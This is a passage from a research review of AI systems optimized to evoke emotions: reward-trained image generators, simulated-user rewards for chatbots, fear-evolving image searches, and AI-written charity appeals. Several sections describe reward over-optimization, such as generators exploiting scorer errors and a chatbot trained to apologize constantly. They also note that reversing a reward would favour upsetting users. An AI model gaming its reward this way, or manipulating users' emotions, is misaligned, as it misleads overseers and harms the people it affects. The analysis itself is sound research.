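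Dang and colleagues use an especially simple reward. A frozen predictor estimates a picture's valence $\hat v$ and arousal $\hat a$, and the reward is minus the distance to the target:

$$r = -\sqrt{(\hat v - v)^2 + (\hat a - a)^2}.$$

### Scoring pictures and rewriting prompts

Shu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *EmoFeedback2*, combined reinforcement learning with a second loop that rewrites the prompt. Their system has three parts.

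Shu and colleagues built a scorer by training Qwen2.5-VL, an Alibaba model that takes pictures and text as input, to estimate valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 9 and to name one of eight emotions. At least five people had rated each training picture for valence and arousal without seeing its emotion label. Training rewarded the model when its estimates came within half a point of the average rating. This raised the model's agreement with human ratings from 0.48 to 0.82 for valence and from 0.43 to 0.78 for arousal, where 1 is perfect agreement.

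The scorer then graded pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in groups of eight. A picture received a higher reward the closer its estimated valence and arousal were to the target. Training ran for 1,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting from the original generator.

Textual feedback changes the prompt and leaves the generator's settings alone. When someone uses the system, the generator makes eight pictures, and the scorer picks out the closest to the target emotion and the furthest from it. Qwen2.5-VL compares the two, suggests what to change and rewrites the prompt. The generator then makes new pictures, for three rounds in all. In one example, the prompt changed from a person walking away from a large fire to a person walking away from a "massive, swirling inferno" under a smoky night sky.

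Shu and colleagues measured the results with a separate automatic judge, so the scorer that guided the generator was not also used to evaluate it. The original generator's average error was 1.24 on the nine-point scales. Textual feedback alone reduced it to 0.79, reinforcement learning alone to 0.74, and both together to 0.64. Rewriting the prompt thus reduced the error nearly as much as retraining the generator.

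Shu and colleagues also had 20 raters judge the valence and arousal of pictures that five systems made from 100 prompts. The raters didn't know the target or which system had made each picture. The researchers then compared each picture's average rating with its target.

| System | Valence error (people) | Arousal error (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues' system | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.93 | 0.90 |
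| FLUX | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| EmotiCrafter | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.04 | 0.99 |

Human raters also saw the improvement, though for arousal it was smaller than the automatic judge's scores indicated. The arousal error was lower than Qwen-Image's by 0.36 on one set of prompts and 0.33 on another when measured with the automatic judge, and by 0.18 when measured with human ratings.

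A further test kept the prompt fixed and varied the target. When the system aimed for higher valence, the raters' average valence rating rose in 87% of the steps, and their average arousal rating rose in 84% of the steps when it aimed for higher arousal. The best other system reached 71% for valence and 67% for arousal.

### The same methods for text

Developers can add an emotional direction to a language model's internal activity, much as Wang and colleagues do with video. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) did this with Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and found that stronger steering generally raised a classifier's score for the target emotion. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) had human judges rate how much of each of six emotions they perceived in a text, from 0 to 7. The judges also rated how comprehensible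 the text was, which is useful because steering may make a text less readable as well as more emotional.

For reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent to a picture scorer is a simulated user. In *RLVER* (2025), a language model talks with a simulated user whose emotion score, from 0 to 100, changes after every reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) instead compares several replies to the same message. Each reply scores +1, 0 or −1 depending on whether the simulated user's next emotion is positive, neutral or negative, and training favours the replies that score higher than the others.

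*EIBench* (2026) tracks both how upset the simulated user is and how much they trust the model. The two can change separately, since a reply might calm someone down without making them more willing to talk.

These rewards are closer to evoked emotion than a picture scorer's, because they depend on how a simulated listener is supposed to feel, not on how emotional the text looks. *RLVER* argues that a simulator which updates its score in a consistent, inspectable way is harder to exploit than an opaque reward model. Even so, if the simulated user calms down at every apology, training will produce a model that apologizes constantly, regardless of what real users think of it. The three systems aim to make users feel better, but reversing the sign of the reward would make the same training favour replies that upset the simulated user.

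### What the human raters were asked

In most of the human studies of these systems, participants report what a picture or text conveys. Shu and colleagues asked for perceived valence and arousal, and in a blind study, Wang and colleagues asked for descriptions of clips. Such answers show that people can recognize the intended emotion, but not that they felt it. Someone can correctly rate a picture as unpleasant and intense while feeling slightly bored, particularly when it is one of 500.

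Labeling pictures by the emotion they convey limits the optimization as well as the evaluation. The scorer learns to recognize that emotion and the generator learns to convey it, but neither is trained on what viewers feel.

Two studies did ask people about evoked emotion. Yang and colleagues asked which of two groups of pictures evoked a stronger sense of an emotion, and people chose their system's pictures over Stable Diffusion's about 74% of the time. Lin and colleagues explicitly asked participants about the emotion they themselves felt. Both studies used forced choices between pictures, which rank the pictures but don't measure how strongly people felt the emotion. Neither study compared viewers' feelings with those of people who saw ordinary pictures.

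### When the score outruns the feeling

Even a reward model trained on felt emotion would make mistakes, and optimizing a generator harder against it exposes more of them. Reward over-optimization occurs when the model's score keeps rising after the human response has stopped rising or begun to fall.

This happens when the reward model scores rare outputs far too high. An imperfect correlation alone doesn't cause it. In the earlier example with the eight pictures, fear rises half as fast as the score, but it keeps rising as $k$ grows. Now suppose that one picture in 200 is a tangle of teeth and open mouths, which gets a score of 10 but evokes a fear of only 2 because people can't make out what it is. The other pictures follow the same pattern as before.

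| Candidates (k) | Chance that a tangle is among them | Average score of the winner | Average fear it evokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 4% | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 27% | 8.2 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 10.0 | 2.0 |

A developer who looked only at the score would settle on 1,000 candidates and get pictures less frightening than random ones. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can have the same result because it can make rare outputs common.

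Dang and colleagues saw a related failure when they trained a generator on the emotion reward alone. Asked for a misty lake with "no people" and the highest valence and arousal, it added a person and a boat. They then made a neutral picture from the same prompt and penalized the generator when its picture's content differed too much from the neutral one. With this penalty, a measure of how well pictures matched their prompts rose from 28.6 to 30.2, and a measure of image quality rose from 0.82 to 0.86. The emotion errors also rose, from 1.10 to 1.13 for valence and from 1.38 to 1.49 for arousal. The predictor that supplied the reward also measured these errors, so the version with the best emotion scores may just have been the best at getting that predictor to output the requested values.

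Optimizing for general quality can also lower a model's score on emotion. In *EmoReward*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 with three reinforcement learning methods and their usual rewards for picture quality, motion and matching the prompt. On an automatic test of emotion, the untrained model scored 0.655 and the three trained versions scored between 0.605 and 0.621. Each drop is only somewhat larger than the typical sampling error of a single score, about 0.03, so any one could be due to chance, but all three scores fell.

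People's ratings were more mixed than the automatic test, which had shown only a decline. When 18 people rated videos for 30 prompts, one of these methods got more "good" ratings for emotion than the untrained model (53% compared with 43%), but also more "bad" ones (32% compared with 22%).

Zheng and colleagues address this by combining seven scorers and adjusting the weight of each. For instance, a scorer that reads faces gets no weight when no face is visible. With this change, "good" ratings for emotion rose to 60% and "bad" ones fell to 15%. After each training run, the system also gives more weight to scorers that agreed with the outcome, which is itself a score from a video-quality model. A scorer can therefore gain weight by sharing that model's mistakes. Zheng and colleagues note that this agreement is not an independent measure of emotion. Human ratings collected at several points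 during training would provide one and would show when further optimization had stopped helping.

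## Can a machine learn to frighten people?

Two experiments on fear used people's own reactions instead of a trained scorer. In the first, visitors to a website cast more than a million votes on 500 generated faces, and researchers used the votes to pick the scariest. In the second, 20 people rated pictures of animals for fear, and a program used each batch of ratings to make the next batch of pictures. The second experiment was far smaller, but it gives much better evidence that the optimization itself had an effect.

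### A million votes on 500 faces

Yanardag and colleagues made the Nightmare Machine in MIT's Scalable Cooperation lab. It had two galleries, Haunted Faces and Haunted Places, and their 2021 paper studied the faces. No suitable collection of scary pictures existed to train a generator on, so they made each face in two steps:

1. They trained a generator on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, using a second network that learned to tell its faces from real ones. The generator improved by fooling the second network. Its faces were only 64 pixels wide.
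2. They altered the faces with neural style transfer, which adjusts a picture until it has the content of one image and the textures and colours of another. Every face took its style from the same image.

Visitors voted "scary" or "not scary" on faces in batches of ten. Over nine months, more than 300,000 people from 147 countries cast 1,091,345 votes, or about 2,200 per face. If each face appeared about equally often, that is enough to estimate to within roughly two percentage points the share of visitors who found it scary.

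The votes did not change the generator. They only ranked finished pictures, so this was optimization by selection, with 500 candidates.

Yanardag and colleagues also trained a classifier to separate the 200 faces with the most "scary" votes from the 200 with the most "not scary" votes. It was right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out roughly 100 faces in the middle of the ranking made the task easier, but the classifier had only 100 faces of each kind to learn from. The votes evidently had some connection with visible features, but a generator trained to score well on this classifier would often have been optimizing for its mistakes.

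### What the trial found

Votes can't show whether anyone was afraid, so Yanardag and colleagues ran a trial with an analysis plan registered in advance. They recruited 752 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each to one of three sets of ten faces. One set had received the most "scary" votes, another had received the fewest, and the third was photographs of real people with neutral expressions. Participants filled in the short anxiety and mood questionnaires, and the table gives the differences from the photograph group as Cohen's d.

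| Outcome | Top-voted faces | Lowest-voted faces |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Negative feeling | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Positive feeling | −0.21 | no significant difference |

Both sets of generated faces upset people. The difference in anxiety between viewers of the top-voted faces and viewers of the photographs was d = 0.58, which means that a random viewer of the faces would be more anxious than a random viewer of the photographs about 66% of the time. An expectation effect of average size (0.21) would account for less than half of the 0.58.

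The two generated sets did not differ significantly. The gap in anxiety was 0.10, and with about 250 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.28. A trial would need nearly 1,600 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 0.10. The system frightened people, but these results do not show that a million votes identified a more effective way to do so.

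The comparison was also between extremes, the top 2% of faces and the bottom 2%. A face picked at random would probably fall between them, so selecting faces probably gains less than 0.10 over picking them at random.

More votes would hardly have helped, because the ranking was already precise. The likelier problem is that the 500 faces were too similar. They all came from one generator and one style image, and if they were all about equally unpleasant, there was little difference for voters to find. It's also possible that looking scary has little to do with making people anxious.

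### Why the photographs are a weak control

A Nightmare Machine face differs from a neutral photograph in many ways. It is blurry, often deformed, and has strange colours and textures. The effect size of d = 0.58 therefore includes everything unsettling about a crude synthetic face, whether or not the makers intended it.

Two more groups would have separated these causes. One could have seen the generated faces before style transfer, to show how much the style added. The other could have seen the same faces restyled with a cheerful painting, to show whether this particular style mattered or whether any heavy distortion of a face makes people anxious.

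Modern generators make better faces, but photographs may still be the wrong comparison. Mehta and Buntain's classifier rated generated pictures as leaning toward fear. If viewers react the same way, even an unoptimized generator could frighten people more than photographs do.

### Do people find the same faces scary?

Yanardag and colleagues used collaborative filtering, a method that recommends films by finding people with similar ratings, to look for personal taste in the votes. They took 10,000 visitors, counted a "scary" vote as +1 and a "not scary" vote as −1, and trained the model on 199,436 votes. On another 85,419 votes, its root mean square error was 0.93.

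The model's error of 0.93 is a weak result, because a model that predicted 0 every time would have an error of exactly 1, since every vote is one unit away from 0. The squared errors are about 0.86 and 1, so the model removed only about 14% of the squared error. Even this improvement may not reflect personal taste, because collaborative filtering also picks up faces that almost everyone finds scary and visitors who call almost everything scary. The model had about 20 votes per visitor to learn from, so a longer questionnaire might improve the predictions.

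Votes from neighbouring countries were often similar. The United States and Canada matched most closely, and Japan and Korea were also close, as were Portugal and Spain. Visitors from Greece and Switzerland found one face especially scary, while visitors from Chile and China found another especially harmless.

The country pattern is plausible but hard to interpret. A clustering program always produces clusters, and Yanardag and colleagues report no test of how often neighbouring countries would be paired by chance. The visitors had also chosen to look at a horror website, so those in Chile, for example, may not resemble other Chileans. The countries largely agreed on most of the top faces.

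In the trial, the lowest-voted faces raised women's anxiety more than men's by 6.7 points on the anxiety scale, a gap slightly larger than the faces' average effect of 6.3 points. The researchers had planned to compare genders, but this was the only significant group difference they found, and the top-voted faces produced nothing similar. The result needs to be replicated before other work relies on it.

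### Evolving pictures from live fear ratings

Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel (2024), in *Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience*, used ratings to decide which pictures to make next. They borrowed the approach from experiments on macaques, in which researchers evolved pictures to excite a single brain cell. As in Jang and Kragel's search, a generator turns numerical codes into pictures, and similar codes give similar pictures. For each person, the search ran as follows:

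1. **Generate.** The program picks eight codes at random around a central point, and the generator turns them into eight pictures.
2. **Rate.** The person looks at each picture and rates their fear on a continuous 10-point scale. Meanwhile, a wearable sensor records skin conductance.
3. **Recombine.** The program moves the central point toward the codes that scored highest.
4. **Repeat.** It picks eight new codes around the new point, and continues for ten generations, or 80 pictures.

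In the standard form of this algorithm, the new centre is a weighted average,

$$m_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i z_{(i)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ is the code with the highest score, $z_{(2)}$ the next highest, and so on. The weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and are largest for the best codes. If the two most frightening pictures in a batch look like beetles, the next batch will contain more beetle-like pictures.

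As in best-of-$k$ selection, the generator never changes, but each round starts from where the last one ended. After ten rounds, the search can reach pictures that would almost never turn up among 80 random ones. A person rates every new picture, so there is no reward model for the search to exploit.

Each participant went through three versions of the search. One used their fear ratings as the score, another used their skin conductance responses, and the third, the control, used random numbers. This is a far better control than the Nightmare Machine's photographs because it uses the same generator, algorithm and number of pictures as the other two versions and lacks only information about the viewer.

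Over the last three generations, pictures evolved on fear ratings scored 1.67 points higher for fear than the control pictures, while those evolved on skin conductance ended within 0.05 points of the control. The journal version of the study appeared in *Psychiatry and Clinical Neurosciences* in 2026. *Researchers developed a neural network-based approach for analyzing scary personal experiences* (2026), a notice from Skoltech, the Russian institute where one of the co-authors works, also reports that the pictures grew scarier when ratings guided the search but not when skin conductance did.

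A gain of 1.67 points is substantial on a scale of 10, but it can't be compared directly with the Nightmare Machine's 0.58 because converting it to Cohen's d requires the spread of the ratings, which the conference paper does not give. Fear ratings were also used both to guide the program and to judge its success. The final ratings were of new pictures, so the program could not simply have kept pictures that happened to score high, but participants may have rated how scary an animal is in general rather than how scared they were. A useful check would be to show the same people the final pictures alongside control pictures, then measure their anxiety with a questionnaire.

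The same kind of loop may work for pleasant feelings. In *MindPilot* (2026), ten people rated pictures from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant), and a program used the ratings to choose what to show next. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps. This compares the start with the end, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with a random search.

### Why the search had to stick to animals

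Valevicius and colleagues first let the search vary all 768 numbers in the generator's codes, but the pictures did not settle on any target category. They then took the codes of 2,700 animal pictures and found the 80 directions along which those codes varied most. In this smaller space, which contained only animals, the search settled within about six generations, or 48 pictures.

Geometry probably explains much of the difference. In a space with $n$ dimensions, a random step typically covers only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length along any particular direction. If fear depends on one direction, a random step covers about 3.6% of its length along it when $n = 768$, and 11.2% when $n = 80$. Eight pictures from the smaller space will therefore differ about three times as much in how frightening they are, which makes the differences easier to detect in one person's imprecise ratings.

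A longer search might have worked in the full space, but people get tired. *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception*, which evolved pictures for monkeys, typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 presentations to produce one successful picture. A human volunteer sees only 80 pictures per search.

The researchers also made the task much easier by restricting the search to animals in advance, because many common phobias are of animals. The experiment shows that a program can find frightening animals, but it's much weaker evidence that a program could start from nothing and discover that someone fears dentists.

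### When the body is the wrong signal

Pictures optimized using skin conductance were no more frightening than those from a random search. The signal still looks attractive because it is automatic, hard to fake and can be measured without asking people anything. There are two main explanations for the poor result, with different implications.

The signal may have been too noisy. Skin conductance responds to surprise and novelty as well as fear, and the response tends to weaken as people get used to the pictures. The first picture in a batch could therefore get a high score whatever it showed. If so, averaging over repeated viewings might make the method work.

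Alternatively, the search may have worked, but on bodily arousal rather than felt fear. The pictures offer some support for this. Those evolved on skin conductance and those evolved on fear ratings both mostly turned into insects, while the random search tended toward mammals. Pure noise shouldn't push pictures toward the same animals as fear ratings do. Knowing whether skin conductance rose over the ten generations would help decide between the two explanations, but the conference paper doesn't report it.

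In earlier brain research, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Kawato and Lau (2019), in *Multivoxel pattern analysis reveals dissociations between subjective fear and its physiological correlates*, also found that reported fear and the body's response do not simply go together in brain activity. Taschereau-Dumouchel, Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction between the prefrontal and visual cortices supports subjective fear*, suggest that the visual system may detect features that commonly accompany fear even when the person does not feel afraid. Feared animals often share features such as scales or shells, so a search could produce shiny, many-legged creatures that lack whatever makes such an animal frightening.

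The skin conductance search settled on insects, but their fear ratings were no higher than those of the mostly mammalian control pictures. The search had not learned to frighten people, and being an insect was not enough to make a picture scarier. A developer who checked such a system by looking at its output might reasonably conclude that it had learned to frighten people.

Ratings have a different weakness in that they depend on honest answers. Someone who doesn't want to be frightened can rate a terrifying picture as harmless, and the search will move away from that picture. *Generative AI-based closed-loop fMRI system* (2024) proposes an experiment on this kind of resistance, in which a generator is optimized to maximize a mental state while a person tries to prevent it. So far, the search has worked with ratings, which people can easily withhold, but not with the signal that is hard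 to withhold.

### Does tailoring add anything?

Each person's ratings guided their own search, and Skoltech quotes co-author Gurgen Soghoyan as saying that the personalized approach was successfully implemented. The resulting fear may not have been specific to each person, however, because the searches mostly ended at insects, which many people dislike.

Showing Anna's final pictures to Ben, and his to her, would settle whether tailoring the pictures to each person makes them more frightening. If Anna's pictures frighten Ben as much as his own do, the program has found a common fear, and one good set would work for everyone. If Ben's own pictures frighten him more, the difference shows how much tailoring added.

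A more direct way to tailor a picture is to ask people what worries them. *Pilot study of an anxiety induction method applying generative artificial intelligence* tested this with 34 healthy adults at TU Dresden. An image generator illustrated their worries, and a headset displayed the pictures as a gallery in the room around them. The method was based on the idea that worrying is mostly verbal and abstract, which may help people avoid vivid, upsetting images.

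People reported more anxiety when they saw pictures of their own worries than when they saw neutral ones, though the ratings were only moderate. Those who found the pictures more realistic and accurate tended to be more anxious. Heart rate and skin conductance did not rise significantly, but with 34 people, the study could easily have missed a small bodily response. Because the comparison pictures were neutral, the study also can't show whether tailoring mattered, since pictures of someone else's worries might have been just as upsetting.

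### The four tests

| Test | Nightmare Machine | Evolved animals |
|---|---|---|
| Does fear rise against neutral material? | Yes, anxiety rose by d = 0.58 | Yes, if randomly evolved animals count as neutral |
| Does it rise against unoptimized output? | Not demonstrated | Yes, by 1.67 points out of 10 |
| Is the effect specific to fear? | Unknown | Unknown |
| Does it hold across people and over time? | 752 people, measured once | 20 people, measured during the search |

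Neither study can separate fear from disgust. A deformed face or an insect may be more disgusting than frightening, and the Nightmare Machine trial did not report separate scores for the two feelings. People who are given only a fear scale may use it to report disgust, and the search will then favor disgusting pictures. Asking people to rate both feelings after each picture would reveal this, and the program could then reward fear while penalizing disgust.

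The Nightmare Machine provides better evidence than the evolved pictures about how other people would react, because its trial was much larger, although it drew on workers from one website and its effects differed by gender. A larger study of the evolved pictures should report how many people became more afraid as well as the average change, because a few people with strong phobias could produce an average gain of 1.67.

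Neither experiment provides much evidence about persistence, but a study of a different kind of picture suggests how to test it. In *Neuroadaptive modelling for generating images matching perceptual categories*, researchers used people's brain responses to generate pictures, then invited the same people back one to three months later to view them alongside others that the same model had made from random feedback. Repeating this with frightening pictures would show whether they still frighten people after the delay. A new search would be needed to show whether the procedure can find more frightening pictures once the old ones have lost their effect.

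### Treating phobias

Skoltech presents the evolved pictures as a tool for graded exposure, which treats a phobia by bringing a person closer to what they fear in small, controlled steps. The pictures are meant to become less frightening to the patient during treatment. Someone afraid of spiders might begin with cartoons, move on to photographs and videos, then watch a live spider behind glass, and finally learn to relax with one nearby.

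Some evidence supports exposure therapy on a screen. *VRSPi*, a paper on virtual reality for spider phobia, describes an earlier study in which every participant's fear of spiders decreased after virtual exposure. A generator could make the exposure more gradual. A therapist may have a drawing and a photograph but nothing in between, whereas a search produces dozens of pictures that the patient has rated from mild to severe.

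A therapist would usually want a picture that matches the fear a patient is ready for, not the most frightening one. If the patient is ready for a fear of 4 out of 10, the program should score pictures by how close their ratings are to 4. With a target $t$ and a rating $r$, the score becomes $-|r - t|$, and the therapist raises $t$ as the patient improves. This is a small change to the program, but Valevicius and colleagues tested only the version that pushes fear upward. They also did not treat anyone, so whether evolved pictures reduce phobias is still unknown.

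A therapist could instead use a fixed collection with known ratings, such as the 847 generated pictures in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*. The patient would rate each relevant picture, and the therapist could sort them by those ratings without any search. Evolving pictures would be worthwhile only if it produced better steps or saved time.

The choice of signal matters here too. *VRSPi* describes a system for fear of heights that uses brain waves, skin conductance and heart rate to choose the next level of exposure. If these signals don't match the fear a patient feels, such a system could move a terrified patient up a level or hold back a calm one. Soghoyan says the team plans to guide its own generator with fMRI next. Chen and colleagues made pictures to target the amygdala, and many of them were smiling faces, which is a good reason to keep asking patients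 how afraid they are.

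## Does it work for sadness, awe and other emotions?

The fear experiments each targeted a single emotion. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images* covers eleven, plus a neutral category, in six studies with 2,470 people from 58 countries. It is the broadest test of whether generated pictures make people feel the intended emotion.

### A library of 847 pictures

Most of the pictures were based on photographs. The researchers chose 284 that had provoked strong reactions in earlier studies, along with some neutral ones. ChatGPT wrote a prompt describing each photograph, and image generators such as Midjourney turned the prompts into new pictures. The researchers also invented some scenes.

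The researchers used their own judgment as the optimization signal instead of scoring the results with a program. They repaired hands and faces in the pictures, assessed how well each picture fitted its emotion, and kept 20 per category for testing. They didn't test the pictures they rejected, so nobody can tell how much their selection added.

Participants looked at each picture for four seconds and rated how strongly they felt each emotion, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely), so unlike the viewers in EmoGenie, they could report feeling nothing. In the first study, 589 people rated photographs and generated versions of the same scenes. In the second, another 296 people rated a larger set of generated pictures, most of them based on the team's own ideas. The table gives the average rating of the intended emotion.

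| Intended emotion | Photographs | Generated versions | Second generated set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 5.13 | 5.38 | 5.48 |
| Disgust | 5.39 | 5.10 | 5.27 |
| Amusement | 4.53 | 5.08 | 4.89 |
| Awe | 4.59 | 4.97 | 4.73 |
| Sadness | 5.17 | 4.96 | 4.88 |
| Anger | 5.06 | 4.80 | 4.19 |
| Joy | 4.55 | 4.78 | 4.83 |
| Fear | 4.66 | 4.76 | 4.85 |
| Nurturant love | 4.39 | 4.70 | 4.82 |
| Excitement | 4.14 | 4.12 | 4.40 |
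| Attachment love | 3.52 | 3.73 | 4.66 |

Overall, the generated pictures did about as well as the photographs. They tended to do better on pleasant emotions and worse on sadness, anger and disgust.

The differences for single emotions are less certain than they look, because the library study used only 96 photographs, about eight per category. A simple comparison of all the ratings put the generated pictures ahead by 0.07 points, with a margin of error of 0.07. When the researchers allowed for differences between individual pictures and people, the margin of error grew to about 0.22. The margins of error for each emotion would probably grow at least as much, in which case most of the gaps in the table could be due to chance.

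Results also shifted when the pictures changed. Attachment love rose by nearly a point from the first generated set to the second, while anger fell by 0.6. A later study needed male and female versions of each scene, so the researchers added new pictures with people in them to some categories. In that study, amusement averaged about 4 and anger 3.8. Craving and disgust were steadier, and neither averaged below 4.8 in any study that included it.

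### Which emotions spilled over

A picture can rate high for anger and just as high or higher for another emotion. The intended emotion got the highest average rating on 544 of the 847 generated pictures (64%), compared with 54% of the photographs. This comparison favors the generated pictures, because many of them were variants of ones the researchers had already picked as promising.

Anger was the main problem, because many of the anger pictures also evoked sadness, fear or disgust, much as viewers of EmoGenie's anger scenes often reported disgust. The researchers don't regard this as a failure, because unpleasant emotions tend to occur together in life. That is reasonable for a psychologist who wants a realistic reaction, but a system meant to evoke anger without sadness would still have failed.

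People reported fairly strong emotions, but on the same seven-point scale they rated the generated pictures only 2.3 for how "arousing" they were, and the photographs 2.2. Some participants may have read the word in its sexual sense. If they didn't, the low ratings would suggest that some were rating what a picture was obviously about rather than how it made them feel.

### Does it help to tailor pictures to a culture?

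The researchers adapted selected scenes to six broad cultural settings: African, Arabic, Asian, Indian, Latin American and Western. Local experts checked the first batch of pictures, and the researchers corrected about a third of them. Some experts objected that pictures of Africa focused too much on poverty, or that traditional clothes looked forced.

People then rated pictures that matched their own region and pictures that did not. Matching raised ratings of the intended emotion from 4.61 to 4.70, a gain that is probably real but tiny. When people compared pictures side by side and said that one evoked "slightly more" or "slightly less" of an emotion, their earlier ratings of the two differed by 0.32 points on average, more than three times the gain from cultural matching.

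The gain was largest for attachment love and amusement, at about 0.2 points each, and there was none for joy. The researchers suggest that people everywhere now see similar images, or that emotional reactions vary less between cultures than they had assumed. The changes may also have been too shallow. Swapping faces and clothes leaves the scene the same, and a scene with a pet dog may not work where people don't keep dogs as companions.

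### Do the body and brain agree with the ratings?

The library relied entirely on what people reported. Gilbert and colleagues also recorded people's bodily and brain responses to photographs and to generated versions of those photographs. They measured two signals in the brain's electrical activity. One is a wave that peaks roughly half a second after a picture appears and is larger for emotional pictures. The other is the alpha rhythm, which weakens more when people look at something emotional.

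The table shows how well each measure separated emotional pictures from neutral ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The two rounds used different people and pictures.

| Measure | Photographs, round 1 | Generated, round 1 | Photographs, round 2 | Generated, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal ratings | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Late brain wave | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Alpha rhythm | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
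| Pupil size | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.76 | 0.59 |

People rated generated pictures and photographs almost alike, but their brain and pupil responses mostly differed less clearly between emotional and neutral content when the pictures were generated. In the first round, the pupil measure failed only for the generated pictures. The researchers blamed this partly on the black background, but photographs on the same background still widened people's pupils.

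Part of the gap comes from the neutral pictures. In both rounds, generated neutral scenes produced a larger late brain wave than neutral photographs did. Perhaps small oddities in a generated street or chair hold people's attention. The difference is further evidence that ordinary photographs are a weak control for generated pictures.

In *Neural Responses to Natural Versus AI-generated Affective Images*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 28 people as they viewed 60 photographs and 60 matching generated pictures. Both kinds activated the insula, a region involved in emotion. A program trained to use visual cortex activity to classify the photographs as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant could also classify the generated pictures. These early results are encouraging, but the visual cortex also responds to shapes and layout, which matched pictures share, so the program may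 have detected similar scenes rather than similar feelings.

Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond traditional stimuli*, had students in Hong Kong rate generated scenes of accidents, injuries and disasters alongside neutral ones. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own arousal at 5.1 to 5.2 for the negative scenes and 3.2 to 3.8 for the neutral ones. Results were similar for 65 students who had already seen the pictures during another task and 81 who had not. The researchers compared these ratings only with published ratings of photographs by other people in other studies. The question about pleasantness began "This image is…", so it was about the picture rather than the viewer.

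### Deep Empathy

Charities usually want a picture to make viewers feel for the people in it, which is different from feeling sad at the picture. In 2017 the MIT lab that had made the Nightmare Machine tried to produce this empathy with the same technique, neural style transfer. Working with UNICEF's innovation office, it made images of streets in cities such as Boston and London look like bombed Syrian neighbourhoods. The aim was for people to care more about a distant war by seeing it at home.

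MIT Media Lab's *Deep Empathy* mentions a controlled experiment with 3,000 participants but gives no results. The closest thing to a finding is a remark by team member Nick Obradovich in *Researchers want to know what images make us feel more attached*, a magazine article reposted by Brandknew. He said the altered pictures drew as many donations as real photographs of Syrian cities and that participants reported about the same amount of empathy, but the article gives no figures.

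Even if the remark is accurate, a tie doesn't show that the pictures worked, because both kinds may have raised empathy or neither may have. A third group that saw the same streets undamaged would have shown which. It would also help to ask what people felt and for whom, because someone who sees their own city in ruins may be afraid for themselves.

The project also collected data that could be used to optimize images for empathy. Visitors to its website saw two photographs tagged "Syria" and chose the one that made them feel more empathy. People from 90 countries had labelled 10,000 images this way, and the team hoped to train a program that would tell charities which photographs to use. Such a program would be a reward model for empathy, and its scores could also guide a generative model. The summary on Iyad Rahwan's website, *Deep Empathy* (2017), acknowledges that the work raises questions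 about "AI's ability to emotionally manipulate us".

Empathy and donations also need to be measured separately. *Virtual Reality Increases Empathy but Not Donations Towards Child Refugees* (Martingano, Henritze and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomized trial in which virtual reality produced a lasting increase in empathy but did not lead people to give more money.

### Stories and appeals

Researchers have measured empathy itself for written stories. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, people wrote about an experience of their own and then read a story by ChatGPT. Some read a story ChatGPT wrote in response to theirs, while others read one that a program had picked for its relevance from existing ChatGPT stories. Average empathy was 4.30 for the custom-written stories and 3.83 for the others (d = 0.67).

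Tailoring helped much more here than it did with the picture library, and it makes sense that a reply to someone's own story would move them more than a stock one. But the comparison is between separate online studies, so the two groups of readers may have differed in other ways. MIT Media Lab's *Disclosing AI Authors Shifts Attitudes and Empathy Towards Artificial "Experiences"* reports four studies with 985 people in total.

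Short charity appeals give a further hint. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) showed 658 people six posts asking for donations to cancer charities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and graduate students wrote the other half. Readers, who didn't know this, divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. On average, the model's posts received 14.2% of the bonus and the human posts 12.7%. In a second experiment, with 642 people, the human posts came from members of the public competing for a $10 prize. The model's posts received an average of 13.3% and the human posts 10.5%.

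Caffier and colleagues didn't ask what the posts made people feel, so it's unclear whether the model's appeals moved readers more or were just better written. The human writers the model outperformed were also not professional fundraisers.

### What happens when people know it is AI

Telling readers that ChatGPT had written the story reduced their empathy. For the stock stories, average empathy fell from 3.83 to 3.62 (d = 0.27). For the custom-written ones, it fell from 4.30 to 4.02, which works out to about d = 0.4. Custom-written stories labeled as ChatGPT's still drew more empathy on average than unlabeled stock stories.

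An AI label may matter more when money is at stake. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues gave people fundraising letters written by AI or by humans. Both kinds increased donations by similar amounts, but the increase disappeared when readers learned that AI had been involved, even if a person had written the letter and AI had only edited it.

The editing result suggests that the label can weaken readers' feelings even when they don't think the story is made up. Readers might distrust a letter written by a machine because the suffering in it may be invented, but that worry applies much less to a human letter with AI edits. Perhaps readers feel that a charity that uses AI has put in less effort, or perhaps any mention of AI makes them think about technique rather than need.

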